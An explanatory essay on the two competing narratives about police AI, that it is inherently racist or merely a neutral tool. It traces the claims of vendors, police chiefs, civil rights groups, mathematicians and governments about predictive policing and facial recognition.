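# Is police AI racist or a neutral tool? The two narratives and their use in debates over policing technology

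## What are the two narratives, and which police technologies are they about?

Police forces in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast where crime will happen, estimate who may commit it and identify people by their faces. For more than a decade, campaigners, police chiefs, ministers and scholars have argued over whether these systems treat people of different races fairly. Two narratives dominate the debate. The inherent-racism narrative is the claim that police AI is racist by nature, so it cannot be fixed and should be banned or dismantled. The neutral-tool narrative is the claim that police AI has no bias of its own, so only its data, users or rules can be at fault.

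Both narratives have a serious version. People who see inherent racism start from police records, which show whom officers stopped, which streets they patrolled and whose offences they wrote down. Where officers have treated Black people more harshly, software that finds patterns in those records will reproduce that treatment in its forecasts, which then carry more authority because they were calculated. On this view, better code cannot help, because the problem did not come from the code. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a paper on facial recognition, adds the scholar Kate Crawford's broader argument that AI systems exist to classify and that classification is never neutral. Someone who accepts these arguments has little reason to want more accurate software, since accuracy would only make an unjust institution more effective.

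People who see police AI as a neutral tool argue that police already decide where to patrol and whom to suspect, and that without software they rely on habits and hunches nobody can audit. A program applies the same arithmetic to every record. If the results are skewed, they attribute this to the data or to what officers did next, both of which people can correct. Proponents expect greater efficiency and consistency, according to the literature review in *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (2026), and some research suggests that algorithms identify low-risk defendants better than people do. On this view, giving up the software would leave existing bias in policing in place and remove a way to measure it.

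### Framing

Communication scholars call this kind of contest framing. Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, or easier to notice and remember, to promote a particular reading of it. People use frames to define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news. Reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the source, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

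What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman cited an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Seventy-two percent chose the certain programme, but 22 percent chose it when the researchers described it as one under which 400 people would die. Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text may not influence readers, who bring their own ideas to it.

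The two narratives about police AI, sorted by Entman's four functions, come out like this:

| Function | Inherent-racism narrative | Neutral-tool narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | Police AI brings more surveillance, stops and false suspicion to Black and other minority communities | Police have too little time and information to catch offenders, and the tools sometimes give poor results |
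| Name a cause | Racism in policing, which the technology carries and extends | Bad data, careless users or loose rules |
| Judge | The technology is unjust, however accurate | The technology is useful, and blame belongs to whoever misuses it |
| Recommend a remedy | Ban or dismantle it | Clean the data, train the users, tighten the rules and keep it |

Most of the disagreement comes from the row on causes. If the cause is racism in policing, a better-tested program would not solve the problem. If the cause is a faulty dataset, a ban would discard a useful tool over a fixable mistake. Two people can therefore agree that a system flags Black residents more often and still disagree about what follows from it. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a related debate. It applied Entman's functions to 28 news articles,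 opinion pieces and policy papers and reviewed 91 research papers. The public texts traced harm to history and institutions, while the research papers traced it only as far as the dataset and recommended technical reform.

### The positions in between

Few people fully accept either narrative. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from a British workshop with 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics. The workshop's stated concern was racial bias. Mixed groups marked 13 uses of AI as green (low risk), amber (only in a specific context, with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy). The organisers count only three outright rejections. Only one, scoring individuals for their risk of reoffending, was marked red by all the groups that rated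 it, four in total. Every group that rated crime hotspot maps or live facial recognition marked them amber. The conditions for facial recognition included using it only against serious crime and checking who ends up on the list of wanted people.

Half the participants worked for the police, and most came through the network of a national plan to reduce racial disparities in policing, so the result is weak evidence of what the public thinks. Still, they were chosen for their engagement with the issue of racial bias, and they did not call for a general ban.

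Organisations also mix the two narratives. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, wants live facial recognition banned by default, with exceptions for serious need and independent authorisation. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, puts crime prediction in its "adopt with caution" category. The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, reports in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, and promises a watchdog and mandatory independent tests for bias. Anyone who asks for such a test accepts that an algorithm can itself be biased, which the pure neutral-tool narrative denies.

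Some of the disagreement is about policing more than software. Reformists want to improve policing and its tools, while abolitionists want to end reliance on police and prisons. For *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people in the Chicago area about a crime-forecasting algorithm whose developers had reported that it exposed uneven enforcement. Some interviewees saw that finding as a reason to distribute patrols more fairly, and others as a reason to reject such tools. Some of the more powerful interviewees used it to reaffirm existing police practices.

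### What each technology does

Place-based prediction is software that forecasts where and when crime is likely, so that police can direct patrols. It usually uses records of the type, place and time of past crimes to produce a map with some areas marked as high risk. PredPol, once the most widely used product in the United States, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks and marked boxes roughly 500 feet across. Officers then patrolled the boxes, where they might record more crime and so raise the next forecast, a possibility known as a feedback loop. A different method, risk terrain modelling, uses features of the surroundings such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can mark a place where police have not yet recorded a crime.

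Stand-alone products of this kind have declined in the United States. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year, and the company SoundThinking later took over the clients of PredPol's successor, Geolitica. R Street observes that the forecasting has moved into broader packages sold as "real-time intelligence". Britain is moving the other way. In 2025 Amnesty International UK, which campaigns for a ban, counted 32 British forces that had used place-based tools. West Midlands Police uses a knife crime model that, according to the College of Policing's *Knife crime prediction model*, is on average 38 percent more accurate than an ordinary hotspot map, though accurate forecasts do not necessarily prevent crime. The UK government has also commissioned a crime map for all of England and Wales, drawing on data from police, councils and social services.

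Person-based prediction is software that scores or lists individuals by their estimated risk of offending or of becoming victims. It uses arrests, convictions, intelligence reports and sometimes a person's associates. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, launched in 2012, gave residents a score from 0 to 500 for their likelihood of being "party to violence", as a shooter or as a victim. Officers may offer listed people social services along with a warning, while deputies in Pasco County, Florida, made repeated visits, often at night, to people on their list and their families.

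Chicago closed its list in 2019, and Pasco County permanently ended its programme in a 2024 legal settlement. The practice has continued since these notorious programmes ended. Amnesty counted 11 British forces that had used person-based tools. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page described 404 Media's reporting that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

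Facial recognition compares faces rather than making forecasts. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science office, the software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a string of numbers and calculates how similar that string is to others on file. Police choose a threshold between 0 and 1, and the software discards any similarity score below it. Raising the threshold reduces the number of people wrongly flagged but makes the software miss more wanted people.

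Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people that the force draws up for each deployment. If a match scores above the threshold, the system alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person and still need reasonable grounds for an arrest. If there is no match, it deletes the face data immediately. This is the fastest-growing police technology in Britain, and 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it in March 2026. During a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 passers-by, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, planned to put fixed cameras in the West End by the end of the year.

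Retrospective facial recognition starts with an existing image, such as a still from a shop camera, a phone or a video doorbell. The software searches a database of photographs, in Britain mostly pictures taken on arrest, and returns the most similar faces. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that a trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigator, who should weigh it with the other evidence. At most one of the people returned can be the right one, so the result depends heavily on the operator's comparison. Retrospective facial recognition attracts fewer headlines than the camera vans, but British forces use it routinely, running more than 25,000 searches a month on the national database.

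Gunshot detection and number-plate analysis also come up constantly. Gunshot detection uses microphones to locate suspected gunfire and send officers there. Chicago adopted the best-known product, ShotSpotter, in 2018 and later announced that it would end the contract by September 2024. Number-plate analysis uses cameras to log passing vehicles so that police can search for one or follow its movements. Watford's *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (2026) lists it among the established tools of US police, though Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026) noted that officers in Plymouth had unplugged their cameras after a council vote.

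### Four terms

A false positive is a person wrongly flagged, either as a match or as high risk. The false positive rate depends on whether errors are divided by alerts or by faces scanned. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system produced 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were wrong. That is about one in 200 alerts, or 0.0003 percent of the faces scanned. False positives are hard to count for predictive software, because if police visit someone it rated dangerous and no crime follows, the software may have been wrong or the visit may have prevented a crime.

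A proxy for race is a variable that carries information about race even when nobody has recorded it. In a segregated city, a postcode can indicate a person's likely race, much as a first name like Doris can indicate roughly when someone was born.

Disparate impact means that a rule or system burdens one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. An employer who hires only people over six feet tall, solely so that staff can reach high shelves, will turn away far more women than men.

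Human review is the rule that an officer must check a system's output before acting on it. An officer in a hurry may accept the output without checking it, as a hurried writer may accept all of a spell-checker's suggestions.

### Claims that move between technologies

These terms, and the arguments built on them, fit some of the technologies better than others. Facial recognition can be less accurate on darker skin. A place-based program, which does not process faces or match individuals, instead has a disparate impact by burdening everyone who lives in the marked area. The objection that software recycles biased arrest records applies directly to forecasts built from arrests, but only indirectly to facial recognition, where it concerns whose photographs are in the database or on the watchlist. Human review, the reassurance that British ministers offer most often, makes good sense for facial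 recognition because an officer can compare the photograph with the person, but an officer who receives a risk score of 400 has no comparable way to check it.

A claim about bias can be true of one facial recognition system and false of another. The UK government cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, that found no statistically significant difference by age, gender or ethnicity in the live system at the settings police use. In the same factsheet, the government acknowledges that the laboratory found a problem with the algorithm used for national database searches, which was more likely, in limited circumstances, to return wrong faces from some demographic groups. The Home Office expects forces to begin rolling out a replacement in 2027.

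Public argument often ignores these boundaries. Amnesty wants to prohibit both maps and individual scores, whereas the workshop groups accepted maps with conditions and rejected the scores. The trade outlet Biometric Update, in *UK govt building on live facial recognition, announces predictive policing prototype*, described the national crime map as relying on facial recognition, but the government did not list that among the map's data sources, which were criminal records, the locations of previous incidents and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". Some of the confusion comes from the systems themselves, though. Behavioural patterns are information about people, even if the result is a map of places, and whether an objection to person-based prediction applies to the map depends on how its builders use them.

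## Who says that AI is racist, who says that it is a neutral tool, and why?

The debate over police AI began with crime forecasting rather than facial recognition, and supporters of the technology spoke first. William Bratton had run the police in Boston and New York before he became chief in Los Angeles. In the late 2000s, according to the R Street Institute, he began working with federal officials on forecasting crime from data. In November 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, held a symposium on the idea with the Los Angeles police. The agency compared it to Walmart's discovery that people who expect a storm buy duct tape, bottled water and strawberry Pop-Tarts, which let its stores stock up in time. Police could similarly position officers in advance. Walmart's forecast did not depend on anyone's opinion of the customers, and R Street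 attributes much of the appeal of crime forecasting to a similar hope, that an algorithm would send out patrols more objectively than tradition or instinct had.

Race came up early in the debate, in KALW's 2011 radio interview *Former LAPD Chief Predicts The Future Of Policing*. The host, Scott Simon, asked Bratton, by then the chairman of a risk consulting company, whether forecasts might single out certain neighbourhoods and effectively put them under permanent armed patrol. Bratton saw no reason to worry. He said police already went where the crime was, because no city had enough officers to send them everywhere. In the 1990s his department in New York had introduced CompStat, which mapped recent crimes so that commanders could move officers towards them, and he called prediction only "hot-spot policing, significantly enhanced by technology". Simon then asked whether officers might stop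 an innocent person for walking in the wrong area. Bratton said they would not, because the Constitution limits whom they may stop. He was describing the law, but later critics worried about what officers did in spite of it.

Bratton's confidence also rested on his view of what causes crime. In *Big Data on the Beat*, an admiring article in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, he said that he and his colleagues had never attributed crime to racism or poverty, which were influences at most: "the real causes of crime are people—criminals". In Entman's terms, this is a diagnosis of causes, and it does not depend on any software. If offenders cause crime, and police records show where they have offended, then a map drawn from those records shows where officers ought to be. Bratton told the same magazine that officers should treat poor and rich neighbourhoods alike, but he saw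 no reason to think that the records themselves were a problem.

New York police commissioner William Bratton sometimes promoted policing technology carelessly. At the 92nd Street Y's *NYPD Commissioner William Bratton on Policing and Surveillance* (2014), a public discussion in New York, he wondered aloud how police would keep people's trust while using technology that could invade their privacy so deeply. A year later, according to HuffPost's *Back to the Future*, he invited an audience to think of *Minority Report*, the 2002 film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, and boasted that he could now do that in his office. The software's sellers had been trying to put an end to that comparison.

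### Leaving race out of the calculation

PredPol, the company that grew out of the Los Angeles work, made the strongest version of the neutral-tool claim. Its founders were Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and George Mohler of Santa Clara University. In a post republished by Santa Cruz Tech Beat (2014), the company said that it used only the place, time and date of past crimes and therefore raised no "profiling concerns". In its sales text on Govlaunch, a directory of technology for governments, it claimed that because it never used demographic, ethnic or economic information, its method "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" that had come with rival systems.

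The claim that mapping places instead of listing people "eliminates the possibility" of civil rights violations was partly fair, because some rival systems did list people. Chicago police warned Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, that an algorithm had put him on their "heat list" and that they were watching him. A map of boxes cannot single out a person by name. But an officer can still stop someone in a marked box because of race, and boxes that fall mostly on Black streets have a disparate impact even when every officer behaves well. Brantingham more cautiously told City Journal that the software was "less subject to the biases" that come with assumptions about what drives crime. That claim can be tested, but the absolute one could be true only if a calculation that ignores race never produced racial disparities.

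In 2021, The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet, reported that PredPol's founders had written a paper in 2018 estimating that their algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis up to 400 percent more than white ones. They presented the paper at an engineering conference that police seldom attend. PredPol did not share it with its police clients. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said this was because the study was academic work done independently of the company. The paper also proposed an adjustment that spread the predictions more evenly. The adjusted forecasts matched later crime reports less well, although the founders thought they might still be more accurate than human forecasts.

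MacDonald did not adopt it, saying it would take protection away from the neighbourhoods where people were most likely to become victims. When The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo found large racial and income disparities in millions of the company's real predictions and asked whether these concerned him, he did not answer directly and said the software mirrored reported crime.

MacDonald's point about protection is serious. If burglars strike poor districts more often, sending fewer patrols there also treats people unequally, and poor people lose by it. But the company had told police chiefs in its brochure that unfairness could not arise, whereas MacDonald now accepted that the burden fell unevenly and said that it was worth it. A city council could debate that judgment and vote on it, but the brochure's claim left nothing to debate. Elgin, Illinois, had stopped using the software,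 and its deputy police chief, Adam Schuessler, told the reporters that he would compare it to "policing bias-by-proxy".

### From audits to abolition

Civil rights groups began with concerns that any statistician might have shared. Chris Calabrese of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told City Journal that bad data gives bad results, that outsiders could not inspect the algorithms, and that it mattered what officers did with the forecasts. Asked whether the ACLU would work with PredPol, he hesitated, then said that its door was always open.

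On 31 August 2016 the ACLU, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and 15 other organisations published a joint statement, ACLU's *Predictive Policing Today* (2016). They wrote that American policing was biased against communities of color and that prediction threatened to lend it a "misleading and undeserved imprimatur of impartiality". They also argued that because police statistics mostly document officers' own responses, forecasts would add enforcement where there was already too much. The statement contains most of the inherent-racism narrative, including the idea that calculation makes prejudice look objective.

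Their demands, however, were reformist. They wanted vendors to disclose their data and methods, independent experts to test each system before it was widely used, and public audits with results broken down by race and neighbourhood. They also thought data might help authorities find people with mental illness who needed treatment rather than punishment. Because police misconduct follows patterns, forecasting might also identify officers at risk, and departments could offer them training. These proposals suggest that they did not consider prediction inherently racist.

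Others were already arguing that repair missed the point. *Broken Windows, Broken Code*, an essay in the online technology magazine Real Life, compared the search for unprejudiced programmers to the theory that police racism comes from a few bad apples, because both look for faulty individuals and leave the institution alone. In Los Angeles, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group that had fought police surveillance for years, called in 2018 for the city to dismantle predictive policing altogether. Its best-known organiser, Hamid Khan, had also demanded that the police department's inspector general audit PredPol. By his account, the answer in March 2019 was that the software was too complicated to audit. An answer like that could easily lead people to stop asking for audits.

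Academics supplied the vocabulary. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, argued in *Race After Technology* (2019) that new systems can reproduce old inequalities while people take them for more objective than the openly racist systems they replaced. She called this the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South. The phrase has spread because it places an unfamiliar technology in a history that American readers know. Her subtitle refers to "abolitionist tools", however, which suggests she thought technology could serve more than one side. The same year she edited *Captivating Technology*, a collection on technology and punishment. In one chapter, *This Is Not Minority Report*, Scannell traced how discussion of predictive policing keeps returning to the film, largely because people feel uneasy about what a computer may know about them.

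### "Driven by math"

The dispute reached a mass audience in January 2019, when Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected Democratic congresswoman, spoke at an event honouring Martin Luther King. She said that technologies such as facial recognition always carry over racial inequities, because people make algorithms and build their own assumptions into them. BreakerMag's *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Is Absolutely Right About Racist Algorithms* quotes her as saying, "If you don't fix the bias, then you're just automating the bias." Ryan Saavedra, a reporter for the conservative *Daily Wire*, tweeted that she "claims that algorithms, which are driven by math, are racist".

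Saavedra's tweet is a crude version of the neutral-tool narrative, and it does not rebut Ocasio-Cortez. Arithmetic treats every number alike, but people choose which numbers to feed in, what to predict and how many mistakes to tolerate. Columbia Engineering's *Yes, Algorithms Can Be Biased. Here's Why*, a computer scientist's explanation, judged her "basically right" for similar reasons. Her critics could have objected more convincingly that "always" is too strong, because whether a given system treats races differently has to be measured.

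Ocasio-Cortez had not claimed that algorithms are inherently racist either, since she talked of fixing the bias, which implies that it can be fixed. Her word "always" suggested abolition and "fix" suggested reform, but the argument that followed mostly ignored "fix". Even her defenders adopted Saavedra's version of the remark. In the *New Statesman*, Bush (2019), in *Of course algorithms are racist. They're made by people*, gave the example of public soap dispensers, whose sensors people with dark skin learn to trigger with their paler palms. He thought the remark was obviously right and was more interested in whether algorithms are better than the people who make them. New, in *Being Progressive Shouldn't Mean Being Anti-Algorithm*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data, also called her comments correct but worried that progressives would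 turn against algorithms that could serve their own cause. Both men accepted that an algorithm can be biased, but neither thought this settled whether to use it.

### The summer of 2020

In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and the protests that followed moved the argument from software to policing as a whole. In June a group of American mathematicians wrote an open letter urging colleagues to stop working with police, particularly on predictive software. Salon's *Mathematicians urge peers to stop working on racist "predictive policing" technology* (2020) quoted them as saying it was "simply too easy to create a 'scientific' veneer for racism". Hot Air's *Mathematicians want to break with police, stop working on "predictive policing"* (2020) quoted more of their stated reason, which was the structural racism and brutality of American policing. Given that reason, more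 accurate forecasts would not have been grounds to resume the work. Hot Air's conservative commentator joked about the mathematicians' journal having a swimsuit issue and expressed the neutral-tool narrative in passing, describing the tools as ones police use "to more efficiently target and prevent crime".

That autumn, the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* printed the letter as *Boycott collaboration with police* (Aougab et al., 2020). Mathematicians disagreed about it, and the editors printed three letters against it alongside, one of them by the prominent researchers Ingrid Daubechies, Ezra Miller and Cynthia Rudin. The Just Mathematics Collective, a group that had formed during the protests, answered the three letters in *Towards a Mathematics Beyond Police and Prisons* (2020). The collective conceded that the opponents' arguments varied, but described them all as against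 the boycott "in spirit".

In July, *MIT Technology Review* ran the headline "Predictive policing algorithms are racist. They need to be dismantled," which has become shorthand for the narrative that police AI is racist. The subheading was milder ("If we can't fix them, we should ditch them"), and the article was more conditional still. Several people in it, including Yeshimabeit Milner, wanted a moratorium on flawed tools until there was an agreed way to make them fairer. Quoting the headline as the article's finding therefore misrepresents the reporter's argument.

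The article centers on Milner, who was at high school in Miami in 2008 when police arrested around 25 students after a protest at a mostly Haitian and African American school nearby. She had known some of them since elementary school. In 2017 she cofounded Data for Black Lives, which by 2020 coordinated about 4,000 engineers, mathematicians and activists. She objects that each arrest went into police records, and that an algorithm trained on such records would later rate young Black people who had never been near the school as higher risks. She also gave a reason other than racism for the software's spread, saying that cities had run out of money and were "replacing cops with algorithms". She did not expect to stop companies from building such tools, but spoke of changing the culture and giving people ways to push back. In Atlanta her group was teaching data science to people who had been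 in jail.

Dorothy Roberts, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, made the strictest version of the claim that AI is racist. "Racism has always been about predicting," she said, arguing that it makes some groups seem disposed to do wrong and so justifies controlling them. In her view, the problem is treating people as members of a risky class, which cleaner data would not fix. Her argument applies most strongly to software that scores individuals. It applies less to a map of burglaries, unless the map leads officers to treat everyone in the area as a suspect.

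The same article included people who disagreed. Melissa Hamilton, who studies risk assessment tools at the University of Surrey, criticised how courts use them but thought they could do better than judges, some of whom decided bail in an average of 30 seconds a case. "The alternative is a human decision maker's black-box brain," she said. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership on AI, said that people had gone from seeing these tools as a cure for bias to seeing them as a way to entrench it only in the previous few years. Police had not changed their view in the same way. The protests against police bias that led mathematicians to reject the software led New York's police commissioner, Dermot Shea, to want more of it. That June he wrote to his officers that they would make fewer street stops, "perhaps exposing you to less danger and liability", and rely more on data and technology.

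### The two narratives in 2026

Amnesty International's British section had already said in its report on the UK that predictive systems "serve only to supercharge racism". In June 2026 Amnesty International took the argument worldwide, calling on states to ban risk profiling in policing, welfare and migration. By risk profiling it means judging whether a person or group is likely to break a rule. Amnesty wants the ban to apply even where a human makes the final decision, because "there is no technical way to fix societal issues". Ten years earlier the American coalition had asked for audits by race. In Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026), its researcher Alexander Laufer said that it was "impossible to design an objective or neutral risk profiling algorithm". He argued that no data about people can be objective, and that a government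 which predicts offending from past social data will inevitably target the people it has long oppressed.

Amnesty's second argument does not depend on race. Nobody can observe crime or fraud directly, so designers substitute what they can count, such as rearrest for reoffending, or honest mistakes on a benefits form for fraud. Amnesty concludes that the data needed for accurate prediction will never exist. This argument is easier to defend than the first, because Laufer's claim that no data about people is objective applies equally to an officer's memory. The question then becomes whether the data or the memory is more skewed, and which is easier to correct. Amnesty's case also concerns risk profiling, so it would not settle whether police should search photographs for a face.

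Vendors have also changed their pitch. Police1's *Flock CEO highlights role of technology in data-driven policing* (2026) prints in full a 2026 talk by Garrett Langley, the chief executive of Flock Safety, which sells number-plate cameras, drones and audio detectors to American police. Bratton had seen nothing to worry about in 2011, but Langley began from the critics' premise. He said officers used to drive around looking for suspicious activity, which "depends entirely on who's looking", and that the practice was so biased that police questioned innocent people needlessly. "We want to remove any bias in policing," he said, and he argued that a camera does this by finding the actual car. His example was a robbery suspect whose van had been painted to look like a cow. Officers typed in a description, the cameras found the van, and police made an arrest 21 minutes after the emergency call.

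The argument is good for a getaway van with a distinctive paint job, but weaker as a claim about policing as a whole, because people still decide where the cameras go, which plates are on the list and whom to search for. Langley himself mentioned three officers arrested the previous year for misusing the system, mainly to track former partners, and credited his company's logs with catching them. Matches can also lead police to innocent drivers. A motoring journalist wrote in The Drive's *Flock CEO Wants Its Cameras in Every One of America's 17,000 Cities* (2026) that Flock cameras had tracked him for days in Plymouth, Minnesota, until police surrounded him and his wife over a car theft he had not committed.

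Langley's ambitions go well beyond fairness. Brewster's (2025) *Forbes* profile, *Policing Pan Opticon*, described a $7.5 billion business with more than 80,000 cameras and a founder whose goal was to eliminate all crime in America. Techdirt's *Flock Safety Claims It Can Rid The US Of Crime* mocked his forecast that the cameras would end almost all of it in under ten years. He has also tried to claim the campaigners' moral ground. He said in the talk that when a community gives up such tools, the people who suffer are those who cannot afford private safety, and Flock Safety (2026) highlighted his closing line that safety should not depend on "the color of your skin". This puts MacDonald's argument about protection at the centre of the sales pitch.

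In Britain, ministers make the optimistic case for facial recognition. Announcing new laws on 4 November 2026, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called it "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching", according to the Home Office. Langley had made the same comparison, saying that his customers rated his cameras' impact as being as big as DNA. The comparison is flattering because juries and the public tend to think of DNA as impartial evidence. But Mahmood was talking about results, and she went on to say that use of the technology must be fair and proportionate. Her department made a stronger claim of neutrality, describing its new algorithm for searching photographs as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". Testers can show that an algorithm made errors at similar rates for the groups and settings they examined. The claim that it is "without bias" goes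 further than any such test could support, and it doesn't address whose photographs police hold.

### Keeping the tools, changing the job

R Street's July 2026 assessment explicitly takes a position between the optimists and the critics. It accepts the critics' account of the data, including the feedback loop, but sees this as a reason to insist on openness and regular audits, not "a reason to abandon the technology". It prefers methods that anyone can inspect. It also attributes the harm to what police do with a forecast. Programmes that pair a warning to high-risk people with real offers of help have a good record, in R Street's reading, while Pasco County's deputies used much the same kind of data to harass families. An abolitionist would answer that American police departments have shown that they tend to choose harassment over help.

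Alex Chohlas-Wood, a computational social scientist at New York University and former director of analytics for the New York police, shifts the question from whether AI is racist or neutral to whether it could help reform criminal justice. *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), published in the magazine *Vital City* on 18 November, begins with reforms that have stalled. A federal monitor still reports problems with how New York officers conduct stops, many eligible emergency calls never reach the programme meant to divert them from police, and the city looks certain to miss its legal deadline for closing the Rikers Island jail. Chohlas-Wood argues that reform makes overworked staff check more and weigh more alternatives, and that the city cannot afford to hire enough people to do this. He suggests that AI might take on some of the work.

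An earlier article of his, summarised in NYU Steinhardt's *Can policing be improved with AI?*, gave the examples of analysing old emergency calls to find those that a mental health team could handle, and reviewing body-camera footage to flag good and bad conduct by officers. These are close to what the civil rights coalition proposed in 2016, when it asked why police did not use prediction on themselves. The idea fits neither narrative well, because it treats the technology as useful and uses it to detect police misconduct.

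### What each speaker gains

People on each side tend to explain the other's position by its interests, and those interests are real. Companies market their software as objective because their customers need it to be. A police chief accused of discrimination has an obvious use for software that supposedly cannot discriminate. PredPol also, in effect, paid for its reputation. *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops*, an essay by the writer Jackie Wang (2017), describes how the company offered half-price contracts to departments that agreed to serve as "showcase cities" and provide testimonials. Alhambra, California, paid $27,500 in 2012 and agreed to praise the product on request and introduce other agencies to it. R Street adds that several people who wrote the most favourable study of PredPol had a financial stake in the company.

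None of that makes PredPol's claims false. The company said that its software did not use race, and The Markup's reporters described the same three inputs that the company did. PredPol's mistake was to infer "no civil rights violations" from this, and a reader can see that mistake without knowing who profited from it. Motive matters more for the testimonials, because a reader can check an argument but has to trust a police chief's praise, which is weak evidence if he was not free to say otherwise.

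Wang's essay is best known for explaining what police gain from forecasting software. She writes that critics associate police with arbitrary force and racial domination, which leaves police short of legitimacy, the public's acceptance of their right to give orders. In 2011 David Weisburd and Peter Neyroud, two prominent advocates of research-led policing, wrote that police must embrace science "if police are to retain public support and legitimacy". Software helps because it seems to take the decision away from individual officers, so a patrol that once looked like prejudice now looks like the result of a calculation. But the forecasts are based on old patrol records, so officers return to the same poor neighbourhoods, now with an apparently scientific justification. Wang finds a precedent in the work of the historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad, who showed how scholars treated the prison figures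 in the 1890 census as proof that Black Americans were criminal by nature, while they increasingly blamed poverty for crime among European immigrants.

Most of this argument would be just as true of software that worked. A department might gain legitimacy by using science to police better, which is presumably what Weisburd and Neyroud had in mind, and the public would then be right to trust it more. So the desire for legitimacy does not show that the forecasts are skewed. That conclusion depends on the claim about the records, which Wang also makes and which has to be tested against evidence about particular police data. Her essay also documents the hopes of developers and reformers more than the results. Bratton feared in 2014 that technology would reduce trust in the police, and by 2020 cities were embarrassed to own PredPol.

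Campaigners also benefit from calling the software racist. Few people have seen a crime forecast, but many know about stop and search, segregation or a relative's arrest. The charge connects the software to an injustice people already recognise, and it gives groups with different priorities something to oppose together. Laufer openly presents Amnesty's report as a source of arguments for advocates, officials, lawyers and judges who want to contest these systems. Organisations that exist to fight injustice may have an interest in finding it, but the racial disparity in arrests does not depend on their motives. Black Americans are more than twice as likely as white Americans to be arrested, according to Justice Department figures cited by *MIT Technology Review*.

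The people in the middle have interests too. R Street favours limited government, so its call to spend no public money on unproven products would suit it whatever the product. Chohlas-Wood runs a university laboratory that works on algorithms for public policy, and he once ran analytics for the police department he now wants to reform. That history could make him too hopeful about what data can do inside a police force, but it also means he has worked with the records that everyone else in this argument describes from outside.

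## What would it mean for a technology to be racist, or to be neutral?

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that algorithms carry over racial inequities, and Ryan Saavedra answered that they are driven by math. Both can be right, because "racist" and "neutral" each have several meanings. Someone who calls a crime map racist may mean that its designers intended harm, that it uses race in its calculations, that it learned from discriminatory records, that it burdens one race more than others, or that it serves a racist police force. Someone who calls the map neutral may mean that it ignores race, that it makes mistakes equally often for every group, that it has no purpose of its own, or that it is fairer than the officers it replaces. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a better design could fix some of these faults but not others.

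### Meanings of "racist"

A technology could be called racist because its designers set out to harm a racial group. They would leave evidence in emails, specifications or testimony, and a new team could write an honest program. Hardly anyone accuses the makers of crime-forecasting software of this. But the linguist John McWhorter treats intent as the whole question, arguing in *Time* that machines cannot be racists because they have "neither brains nor intention". Benjamin (2019) quotes him in order to disagree in *Engineered Inequity*, a chapter of *Race After Technology*. One of her examples is an insurance adjuster who bears nobody ill will and enters people's credit scores. Those scores partly reflect US government housing and economic policies that concentrated wealth among white people, so an adjuster who does the job properly prolongs the discrimination.

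McWhorter is right that software has no motives, but Benjamin is asking about the people who keep using it. She argues that designers perpetuate a racist system if they see a discriminatory effect, have the power to change it and carry on as usual. The question then becomes what they knew later and why they did nothing, rather than what they wanted at the start. PredPol's chief executive, for example, had a reason for turning down an adjustment that would have spread the forecasts more evenly. On this view, whether that reason was good matters more than whether anyone at the company disliked Black people.

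A program that uses race is the easiest kind to detect, since an inspector only has to read its list of variables, and a designer can delete race from the list. But a calculation that uses race is not necessarily unfair. If police records exaggerate offending by one group, a designer may need to know people's race to correct for it.

To show that the data record past discrimination, a researcher has to compare police records with something that officers did not write, such as a survey of victims. Designers could reduce the problem by leaving drug offences, which officers mostly find by searching for them, out of a crime forecast and keeping burglaries, which victims report. They can also adjust skewed figures if they know roughly how large the skew is. The criminologist Ugwudike argues in *Predictive Algorithms in Justice Systems and the Limits of Tech-Reformism* (2022) that such repairs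 are useful only if they take account of the unequal conditions that produced the data. Otherwise the police force will keep supplying the same kind of records.

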